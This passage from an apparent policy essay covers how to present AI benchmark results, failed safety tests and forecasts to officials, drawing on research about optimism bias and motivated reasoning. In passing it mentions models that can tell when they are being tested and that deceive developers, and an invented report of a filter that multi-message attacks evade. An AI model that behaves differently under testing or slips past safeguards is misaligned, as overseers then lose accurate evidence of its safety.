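When Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 52% of cases. This is a strong reason to treat a developer's unrepeated score as less certain than its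 published interval implies, because the interval covers only chance variation within one organisation's test.

The card's design draws on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with 12 people from nine organisations, including technical evaluators, AI engineers and people who work on policy. The interviewers asked which missing details would stop these people from using a result and which were only useful to have. Interviews are a sensible way to find out what people want from a card, but their preferences are an unreliable guide to what improves their judgment. Vivalt and Coville's participants paid extra for 99% intervals that gave them no more information. None of the card's four warnings covers the width of a score's confidence interval, so a writer would still have to add that.

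Sample sizes, side-by-side comparisons and single units have each helped in at least one experiment, but none of those experiments used AI evidence. We therefore don't know whether any of these formats, including the cards and the table above, helps officials judge AI results. A useful test would show half the officials a one-sentence headline that includes the interval, and the other half the table. Within each half, some people would see a narrow interval and others a wide one. If the table works, the gap in updating weight between the narrow and wide intervals should be larger among those who saw it, and closer to the gap that Bayes' rule gives. If the table merely makes everyone update less, it has made them distrust AI tests in general, including the good ones.

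## Reporting results that people did not hope for

Even when a good table shows an official how large and how certain a result is, the official may give it less weight because it is unwelcome. Vivalt and Coville found signs of this asymmetric optimism among the people they questioned about development programmes. Whether the same would happen with AI evidence depends on what causes the bias and which AI results count as good news.

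### How a small misreading moves a belief

In Vivalt and Coville's model of the bias, people update correctly, but on a result they have misread as better than it is. The median official in the study misread results by about 0.52 percentage points. If such an official expected a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points and gave new results half weight, their updated estimate would be about 0.26 points higher than if they had read the result correctly.

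| Result of the study | Belief of an unbiased reader | Belief of the median official |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 (up 1) | 4.26 (up 1.26) |
| 3 points | 3 (no change) | 3.26 (up 0.26) |
| 2.7 points | 2.85 (down 0.15) | 3.11 (up 0.11) |
| 1 point | 2 (down 1) | 2.26 (down 0.74) |

In the third row, a slightly disappointing result makes the official more hopeful. More studies don't correct this, because the official misreads each one by the same amount. If the studies average 3 points, the official's belief will settle at 3.52.

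The figure of 0.52 is uncertain, because even if officials had no bias, chance would produce a median at least this far from zero about one time in 18. The medians for aid staff (0.22) and researchers (0.18) were lower, but those differences could also be due to chance. If the official in the example had the median bias for all three groups combined (0.23), they would move up by 1.12 after the good result and down by 0.89 after the bad one.

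AI results can be much further from what people expected than the results in Vivalt and Coville's study, and at that distance it matters what form the bias takes. If people misread bad news by a fixed amount, the bias hardly changes their response to a dramatic result. For example, news 20 points worse than expected would lower their belief by 9.74 points instead of 10. But if they give bad news a fixed fraction less weight, the error grows with the size of the surprise. The study's participants all saw results about equally far from their expectations, so we can't tell from it which is right.

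### Where the bias appears

The clearest evidence comes from studying how people judge themselves. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) gave 656 students an IQ test and asked them how likely they were to have scored in the top half. Each student then received four hints, which read "top half" or "bottom half" and were each correct 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a student who starts at 50% should move to 75% after one good hint or to 25% after one bad one. On average the students moved only 35% as far as they should have, and good hints moved them 15% more than bad ones. Students who received two hints of each kind finished more confident than they began, even though the hints cancelled out.

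When participants judged a robot's score instead of their own, they came much closer to Bayes' rule. This suggests that pride, rather than difficulty with probabilities, is an important cause of their errors. Mobius and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Eil and Rao, on beauty as well as intelligence, in which the strength of the feedback affected people's answers less when the feedback was bad.

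Psychologists have argued for a decade over whether people are also biased about their own future. In the usual task, people estimate their chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery, then see how common each one is and estimate again (Garrett and Sharot, 2017, *Optimistic update bias holds firm*). Sharot and others found that people changed their estimates more when a misfortune was less common than they had thought. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016, *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*) called this pattern a statistical artifact and found no optimistic updating in five experiments of their own.

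One of their objections is that the usual method can count good news as bad. Someone may put their own risk of robbery at 10% because they are careful, believe that a typical person's risk is 40%, and then learn that the typical risk is actually 30%. The usual method records this as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%, but it is good news for this person, who could reasonably lower their estimate of their own risk.

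Garrett and Sharot replied that such cases are few, and that the bias remained in two studies that also asked people about the typical person's risk. They attributed some of Shah's results to a different artifact. If an event happens to 10% of people, a guess can be 90 points too high but only 10 points too low, so downward corrections tend to be bigger. When most events were rare, even simulated participants who answered at random appeared biased.

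Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported the same "optimistic" pattern for neutral events, where optimism is impossible. An example of a neutral event is whether the next passing car will be black (Medical Xpress, 2021). A later paper, *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, failed to replicate the finding. Neither artifact affects the experiments by Vivalt and Coville or by Mobius and colleagues, which gave people good and bad news of equal strength.

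The bias looks weaker when pride and personal danger are absent. In one laboratory task, participants had to work out which of two urns a computer was drawing coloured balls from. Some stood to receive £10 if it was one urn and 10 pence if it was the other, but they gave no extra weight to draws that favoured the £10 urn. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) found that unequal payments did shift beliefs in a similar task, but by only 1.7 percentage points. Participants in that task had two competing models for interpreting the draws, and the shift was largest among those who adopted whichever model fitted best. AI test results are usually open to far more interpretations than draws from an urn.

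Beliefs about other people's welfare matter most here, because much of the concern about AI is about harm to society. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* tested over 1,500 people on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality. They did not trust good news more than bad, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a bias a third as large as the one found in politics and in people's judgments of their own performance. Garrett and Sharot (2014), on Sharot's side of the dispute, found something similar in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*. They concluded that people's prior beliefs could explain their uneven updating about risks to the population, but that the bias about their own risks was robust.

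Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study may have shown optimism about school enrolment in other people's countries because many of them worked on development programmes, and good results reflected well on their profession. Effect size could also explain the optimism. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) found that policymakers overestimated the quality of the evidence for programmes with large effects. In Vivalt and Coville's study, good news always meant a larger effect, so the design can't show whether participants trusted it because they liked it or because it was large.

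### When people want different news

Climate change is a closer comparison for AI, because people disagree about how serious the danger is. In *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* (2016), Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave people unexpected estimates of future warming. Those who doubted that humans were changing the climate updated when the estimate was lower than they had expected, but not when it was higher. Those who strongly believed in man-made climate change and wanted an international agreement on it updated far more when the estimate was higher than they had expected than when it was lower.

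Wishful thinking can't explain the second group's response, since they presumably didn't want the planet to get hotter. They may have enjoyed being proved right, or they may have doubted a low estimate because it conflicted with everything else they had read. Such doubt can be reasonable when a source contradicts a lot of good evidence. Sunstein and colleagues warn that, whatever the reason, showing both groups the same mixed evidence could push their views further apart.

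Averages can hide this split. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, a later study of about 600 people, found that good news moved beliefs only slightly more than bad news on average. But 47% of participants updated more on good news, 33% updated more on bad news and 20% updated equally on both.

### What counts as good news about AI

Suppose a new model is much better than expected at finding flaws in software. A minister may want faster growth and also fear cyberattacks, so this could be both good and bad news to them. The result bears on whether AI will raise productivity and whether it will help criminals. A minister who reasons wishfully could take the test at face value on the first question and call it too artificial on the second.

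An adviser can check for this bias by asking the minister how far they trust the test on each question. The answers can differ for a good reason. For example, a test on a network without active defenders, like AISI's simulated one, is better evidence of a model's skill than of its danger to a well-guarded bank. If the answers differ, the minister should be able to give a reason of that kind.

The explanations above lead to different predictions. The table shows how each would distort someone's reaction to a finding that a model is more dangerous than expected.

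| Explanation | Minister who has promised growth from AI | Safety regulator | Head of the company that built the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe what they hope is true | Updates too little | Updates too little | Updates too little |
| People protect their self-image | Too little | Too much if they had warned about the model; too little if they had cleared it | Too little |
| People favour news that fits their convictions | Too little if they doubt the danger | Too much if they are convinced of it | Depends on their view of AI risk |
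| People find large effects more credible | Too much if the effect is large | Too much if the effect is large | Too much if the effect is large |

These predictions are all inferred from experiments on IQ scores, crime, climate and school enrolment, which don't establish whether officials are biased about AI risk, or in which direction. The prediction for the company leader is probably the most likely to be right, because pride, money and hope all favour the same conclusion. It should reverse for a competitor's model, since a rival's failed safety test is good news commercially. A leader who accepts such a test on a rival's model but finds fault with the same test on their own is showing the bias fairly clearly.

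A leader may also avoid the news. About 10% of the students in Mobius's experiment were willing to pay not to learn how they had done, and less confident students were more likely to be willing. If company leaders behave similarly, those with the most doubts about a model's safety may be the least keen to test it.

Uncertainty about which way readers are biased is a good reason not to exaggerate bad results to offset their optimism. An adviser who did that would push a worried regulator further from the truth, and would lose credibility with everyone once the exaggeration came out.

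### Reporting a failed safety test

More detailed statistics may keep readers from dismissing a bad result. Vivalt and Coville asked participants to estimate a temperature and randomly varied how much detail they saw. People who saw only a best estimate gave it 9 to 13 percentage points less weight than people who also saw a confidence interval, the interquartile range (the range containing the middle half of the values) and the highest and lowest values. Adding only the confidence interval made little difference, but adding the interquartile range as well removed most of the difference between the groups.

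Vivalt and Coville suggest giving more detail when the news is bad. This is sensible advice, but it goes beyond the experiment, which was about temperature, something few people have strong hopes about. Getting readers to give evidence more weight isn't always better either, because a reader who already overreacts to danger would overreact more.

Officials can also accept a bad result and then lose interest in testing. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, worked with the Illinois State Treasurer's Office to test a common way of promoting college savings accounts. The office e-mailed 150,000 residents and offered most of them $10, $50 or $100 to open an account. Only 21 people opened one. The most effective offer, $50, attracted 11 of roughly 37,500 recipients.

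Before publishing their results, Briscese and List surveyed 143 US state officials who ran savings programmes. All of them forecast the results of a small pilot, and a random half were then shown the actual results. Both groups then forecast the full trial. Officials who hadn't seen the pilot results expected the best offer to raise take-up by 19.5 percentage points on average, while those who had seen them expected 1.1 points. The pilot had found almost no effect, so seeing its results moved the average forecast about 95% of the way towards them. This suggests that the officials did not strongly resist bad news. However, nobody in the survey saw a good result, so we can't tell whether they would have updated even more readily on one.

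Briscese and List conclude that the disappointment also made officials less interested in experiments, but the two differences below could each be due to chance. Officials who saw the results put their chance of attending a meeting about future trials at 60% on average, compared with 67% for the others. 4% of them (roughly three people) clicked on links to learn more about trials, compared with 11% of the others (roughly eight). The meeting was also about running trials similar to the one that had just failed, so some loss of interest would be reasonable. When the same officials divided an imaginary $100,000, those who had seen the failure gave 10 percentage points more to trials of a different idea, and took that money from repeating or expanding the failed one.

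Fear of blame could still make officials wary of testing. When Briscese and List showed the results to members of the public, trust in the competence and integrity of the agency that ran the trial fell. A short explanation of why disappointing results are useful reduced the loss of trust in the agency's competence but not in its integrity. Briscese and List (2026) have since planned a follow-up study to find out whether officials dislike experiments, doubt the particular study or expect a public backlash. One group of officials will see evidence that the study was reliable. All of the officials will divide 100 lottery tickets between a free evaluation of a programme they choose and a $1,000 donation to charity, which should reveal more about their interest in evaluation than clicks on a link.

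The closest equivalent in AI is a safeguard that turns out not to work. An official or company leader who responds by testing less will end up relying on safeguards that nobody has checked. A report on such a failure could read like this invented example:

> The filter blocked 62% of attempted attacks (95% interval: 53% to 71%), but its developer had expected 90%. Across the 20 types of attack we tried, the middle half of the block rates ran from 48% to 75%. The lowest was 12%, for attacks spread over several messages. We found this weakness before release. We should next test whether a filter that reads the whole conversation does better.

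The differences in results across types of attack provide the kind of detail that increased updating in the temperature question, and they also show the developer where to look. The fifth sentence distinguishes the filter's failure from the test's success, so a disappointed reader has less reason to blame the testers. The last sentence proposes testing something different, which is what the savings officials wanted to fund after a failure.

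## Presenting evidence to people with a political stake

Motivated reasoning is a particular danger among politicians, because accepting a result may weaken a position they have defended in public. A legislator who has campaigned for strict AI rules, for example, may not want to hear that a model passed a sound safety test.

### A table with one right answer

The clearest evidence comes from Denmark, where city councils run schools, roads and care for the elderly, and councillors have long argued about whether public or private providers do this better. In November 2014, Martin Baekgaard and four colleagues e-mailed all 2,445 councillors, and 954 took part. The researchers first asked the councillors for their views on public and private provision. Later, each councillor saw a table showing how many users were satisfied and dissatisfied with two fictitious providers, and had to say which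 provider had performed better.

Councillors had to calculate percentages to find the answer. Suppose 168 of 200 parents are satisfied with one school and 600 of 800 with another. The second school has many more satisfied parents, but the first has the higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 75%. The experiment used the same rates.

Some councillors saw a table that named the providers only as A and B, and 73% to 77% of them answered correctly, regardless of their attitudes. Others saw the same numbers with the providers labelled public and private. In this group, 84% to 98% of the councillors whose attitudes agreed most with the table answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose attitudes it contradicted most. The pattern appeared for both schools and road maintenance, although one of the four comparisons could have been due to chance.

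The researchers asked councillors only which provider had done better in the table. A councillor with good reason to think private schools are worse could reasonably treat a contrary table as a fluke and still read it correctly. It is harder to rule out that some councillors knew the right answer but gave the one that supported their side.

In a third experiment by Baekgaard's team, on rehabilitation after injuries, councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five, although the team had expected more evidence to reduce the bias. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider did better, but that increase could have been due to chance. Most of the growth came from councillors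 who liked the answer getting it right more often, while those who disliked it hardly changed. An adviser who adds four more benchmarks to persuade a sceptical minister may therefore mainly reassure ministers who already agreed.

### Asking politicians to justify their answer

Making people explain their judgments usually makes them more careful. Christensen and Moynihan tested this remedy on 889 Danish councillors, apparently in the same 2014 survey, using a table about care for the elderly. They told some participants in advance that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed with them. Members of the public later did the same task. The table below gives the estimated share of correct answers among people at the two extremes.

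| | Table contradicts their attitudes | Table agrees with their attitudes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Politicians, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

The requirement made politicians more biased and seems to have made the public less so. The improvement among the public could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant.

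In a separate experiment with 718 councillors, those who had to justify their answer spent 21% longer reading the figures, so the politicians weren't being lazy. The increase in bias came from politicians with at least five years in office, while those elected the year before showed no increase. Experienced politicians tended to cite the figures when they liked them and local conditions when they didn't. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that the job teaches politicians to defend a position, though they didn't design the study to test this.

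Legislators often first discuss an AI evaluation in a hearing, where they have to defend their opinion of it in front of opponents. A private briefing beforehand might let them read the result before they have a position to protect. Nobody appears to have tested this on politicians, but Christensen and Moynihan cite research in which discussion with peers reduced confirmation bias among policy experts at international organisations. Like civil servants, those experts had no voters to answer to, so civil servants may respond to a request for reasons more like the experts than like the councillors.

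### Studies in which officials learned

American studies are more hopeful. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) surveyed 690 state and local policymakers, including some legislative staff. A random group read that experts at several universities had reached one of three conclusions: that needle exchanges don't increase drug use, that genetically modified foods are safe to eat, or that rent control doesn't increase the overall supply of affordable housing. The first conclusion suits Democrats, and the other two suit Republicans.

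The messages raised officials' estimates of expert agreement by 0.08 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also moved policy preferences towards the experts' findings by 0.04 to 0.09, although the smallest shift, on needle exchanges, could have been due to chance. Lee found no significant difference between the parties on these scales. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reran the analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and got almost exactly the same results, which confirms the calculations but adds no data from other officials.

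However, officials who already strongly agree with the experts can't move further up the scale. This can hide bias, because the party that likes a finding has less room to move. In an appendix, Lee acknowledges that the study therefore can't rule out motivated reasoning. Lee also counts whether each official ended up agreeing with the experts. From those estimates, we can calculate what share of the unconvinced officials each message persuaded.

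| Experts' finding | Party it suits | Democrats won over | Republicans won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges don't increase drug use | Democrats | 22% | None |
| GMO foods are safe to eat | Republicans | 15% | 20% |
| Rent control doesn't increase affordable housing | Republicans | 6% | 41% |

On every issue, the message persuaded a larger share of the party it suited, but only the difference on rent control is too large to attribute to chance. Even that difference may not be due to bias, because a Democrat could accept that rent control doesn't create homes and still support it to protect existing tenants.

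Officials also respond to the quality of evidence. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and colleagues describe showing 232 elected local officials either strong evidence on a policy, from several large studies, or weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Ideology had no consistent effect on how officials rated the evidence. Conservatives found strong evidence for cash assistance less persuasive than other officials did, but both groups rated strong evidence on rent control similarly.

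Strong evidence in that experiment increased officials' support for rent control, while Lee's message reduced it. The two studies may have covered different effects of the policy. Even so, both groups of officials shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they were shown, which gives whoever chooses that evidence a lot of influence.

Elizabeth Dorssom, Adam Zelizer and Patricia Kirkland compared legislators with the public in *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025). Legislators began with inaccurate and biased beliefs about what proposals would cost or save, and expert research made those beliefs more accurate. They learned about as well as the public did. Their beliefs also came to match their policy positions more closely, perhaps because the facts changed their positions or because they took in the facts that suited them. By the time they voted, legislators seemed to rely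 on accurate beliefs, which the researchers attribute to the legislative process rather than to any special skill at reasoning.

### Why the findings differ

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The Danish councillors had to work out a conclusion from raw numbers, and a biased reader can stop calculating as soon as the numbers seem to favour their side. Lee's officials read the conclusion in a sentence, so they could still reject it but could not easily misread it.

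Measuring only opinions can also obscure bias. Suppose each politician in Christensen and Moynihan's experiment had moved their opinion by one point in whichever direction they thought the table pointed. Among those who didn't have to justify their answers, 57% of the politicians whose views the table contradicted most would have moved towards the evidence and 43% away from it, an average shift of 0.14 points towards the evidence. Those whose views it suited best would have shifted 0.84 points towards it on average. A researcher who measured only opinions could truthfully report that both groups had followed the evidence on average, even though one had moved six times as far.

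The choice of issue is a weaker explanation, because Danish councillors misread tables about road maintenance, while American officials learned about drug policy and rent control, which are surely more divisive. The source may have mattered, since Lee's messages cited university experts and the Danish tables cited nobody, but no study here varied only the source.

Hostility can also make people respond to evidence in a more biased way, at least among the public. Kim, in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, ran two experiments with about 6,000 Americans on Obamacare, the US health care law. In the first, Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the evidence they read, even when it went against their own side, and the gap in their attitudes to the law shrank by about 4 percentage points on average. In the second, Kim made some participants feel hostile to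 the other party before they read the evidence, or added insults to the text. These participants became less receptive to unwelcome evidence and more receptive to welcome evidence, and the parties ended up further apart.

Kim assigned the hostility at random, so differences in what the two parties already knew or valued can't explain its effect. Hostility can't explain why the Danish councillors misread their tables, since nobody had provoked them. But the councillors who had to justify their answers also had to imagine an opponent, which may have made them more combative.

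### Whether AI safety has become a party issue

AI began as an unusually non-partisan subject in the US. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, January 2026) analysed a survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. About two thirds said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. However, the sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the true gap on that question could be as large as 20 points.

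The parties disagreed more about what governments should do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. They also disagreed when a question about AI involved an older dispute. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

State bills followed the same pattern. In 2019, a Republican legislator in Idaho proposed a bill requiring that software for deciding whom to release before trial be free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. The sponsor narrowed the bill to require only public access to the software's data and documents, and it passed unanimously. Illinois passed a bipartisan law that year requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. In 2021, a small group of Republicans voted against a proposal that some employers also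 report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

None of these bills dealt with catastrophic risk or models that deceive their developers. A finding that a model can tell when it is being tested is not obviously tied to any party, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* found that new technical problems divided legislators less than familiar ones such as racial justice. But the usual responses to such a finding, including audits and limits on release, are the kind of government action that did divide legislators. A brief should therefore present the result separately from any recommendation, so that a reader who dislikes the policy has less reason to reject the evidence.

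Jacobson and the Schiffs think the chance for agreement is shrinking as AI companies coordinate their lobbying more and legislators consider stronger rules. A more recent but rougher look at Congress suggests that party predicts what members fear about AI better than it predicts whether they expect AI to become powerful. An analyst had Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, research every member's public statements, and found no substantial ones for 151 members. The analyst listed 21 members who took seriously the prospect of AI with human-level general ability: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

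Sanders and nine of those ten Democrats had also expressed some concern about safety, according to the analyst's labels. Only four of the ten Republicans had, and most of the others were mainly worried about losing a race with China. An AI model collected these public statements, which may differ from what members believe. A survey asking members of Congress from both parties for probabilities, as the Institute for Security and Technology asked security experts, would be much better evidence.

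### What might help

Removing labels is the best-supported approach. Without them, councillors' attitudes didn't affect their answers. Councillors whose side had done worse became more accurate, but those whose side had done better lost a cue that had helped them. An adviser could call two AI models A and B, ask an official which did worse and how much the difference matters, and only then reveal the companies and countries behind them. Hiding the country may matter most, given how many members of Congress see AI as a race with China. The official still needs to know the names, and who ran the test, before deciding how far to trust the result. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI results, and it can't work when everyone already knows which model is being discussed.

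Writers should also do the arithmetic for readers and state the conclusion in words. "Model A's safeguards failed in 16% of attacks and Model B's in 25%, so A's did better" is much harder to misread than a table of counts. Lee's results suggest that writers should attribute such a sentence to independent experts where that is accurate. In the state legislators' survey, legislators from both parties, on average, ranked academics and think tanks second among seven groups worth listening to on AI's social and ethical implications. Colorado's 2022 bill on facial recognition drew some Republican votes after six academics testified for it. No academics had testified on the insurance bill, but insurers had also united against that bill, so the academics may not have made the difference.

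In Denmark, adding more evidence of the same kind didn't help councillors who disliked the answer, and requiring politicians to give a justification made their bias worse. Bergan's results suggest that an adviser with limited space should use it for the strongest study instead of several weaker ones. Kim's results suggest leaving out any dig at the other party, or at people who doubted the risk, even if the reader would enjoy it.

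Agreeing with politicians on how to judge a result before it arrives is promising, but it hasn't been tested on them. Christensen and Moynihan describe an earlier study in which left-leaning politicians usually considered academic results less important than pupils' well-being, but considered them more important when public schools had the better academic results. An adviser could guard against this by asking, before anyone knows the result, which measure matters most and what score would be worrying. The adviser should probably ask in private, because a politician who announces a standard publicly has one more position to defend, and the experiment on justification gives some reason to fear that.

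The evidence for using a messenger from the reader's own side is indirect. Grossmann's *When policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that Zelizer's briefings on pending bills made state legislators more likely to cosponsor them, and that colleagues who shared their offices followed. In another of Zelizer's experiments, reanalysed in *Talking* (Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs, 2023), discussing a bill in a bipartisan caucus increased cosponsorship in both parties but didn't make the bill more likely to pass. Colleagues clearly influence one another, but neither experiment compared a messenger from the legislator's own party with one from the other party, and legislators can cosponsor a bill without believing the evidence for it.

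A trusted messenger may also have an interest in the outcome. The head of a trade group for bail companies helped draft Idaho's bill and supported its Republican sponsor throughout. Those companies would have lost business if software had helped judges release more people before trial.

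## Presenting forecasts of AI progress and risk

Tests describe models that already exist, but an official drafting a law for 2028 needs to know about models that nobody has built yet, and about things no test can measure, such as how quickly criminals will adopt those models. A forecast can estimate the probability of the outcome the official cares about. But most forecasts rest on personal judgment, so readers can't check the method as they could with a test. They have to judge a forecast largely by how well the same people predicted similar things before.

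### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The table gives some of Todd's examples. The last row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work. AI 2027 is the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

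| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
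| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | AI 2027: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months.

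The forecasters' own publications mostly support this ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions that 169 people had made in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But everyone underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, superforecasters most of all, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The AI 2027 scenario was too fast, though closer than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

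Not all experts did as badly on mathematics as Todd's example suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the institute's panel of experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast is still slow, but much earlier than 2054.

The evidence on company leaders is more limited. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions, and company leaders made three of the four that failed. Its anonymous compilers choose the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. They also grade each one as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does, even though the difference matters greatly to a minister planning a budget.

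Many missed forecasts may also come from a single error. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who guessed that it wouldn't was wrong about mathematics, coding and time horizons all at once. Todd corrected for this by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since. If a forecaster has already corrected for an error, an official who corrects for it again will overshoot.

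Forecasters' record also depends on what they are predicting. Most correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. But forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, where those with AI did no better than those without. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete all three core tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% for novices with only the internet.

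Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, while virologists guessed 40%. The same caution that made superforecasters the least accurate at forecasting benchmarks helped them here. Officials should therefore give weight to a forecaster's record only when it covers similar questions. A record on benchmarks is little help in judging a forecast of whether AI will cause a disaster.

### Risk under slow and rapid progress

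The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about disasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Participants answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

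| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute summarises the difference in catastrophe risk as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk under rapid progress is more than 12 times as high. The exact ratio means little, though, because few people can tell 0.08% from 0.2% by introspection.

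Forecasting risk separately for each scenario lets officials apply their own view of how fast AI will progress. A minister who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and treats every other future as slow, should put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 1.8% (20% of the 5% risk under rapid progress, plus 80% of the 1% risk under slow progress). At a 60% chance of rapid progress, the figure is 3.4%. News that AI is speeding up should change how likely the minister thinks rapid progress is, but needn't change how risky they think it would be.

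Experts and superforecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Both expert groups thought that if such an event happened, it had an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035, which is a more useful horizon for a government.

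Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who hears only "a 50% chance of a government restriction" would reasonably think the restriction had already happened, so a brief has to include the forecast's definition of a restriction.

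### The November revisions

The AI Futures Project expects much faster change, and in November 2026 it moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed little. Then, on 10 November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029. The November update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

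The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

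Such a surprising result could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. METR's measurement is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If 1.4 is right, AI's own contribution is only about 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

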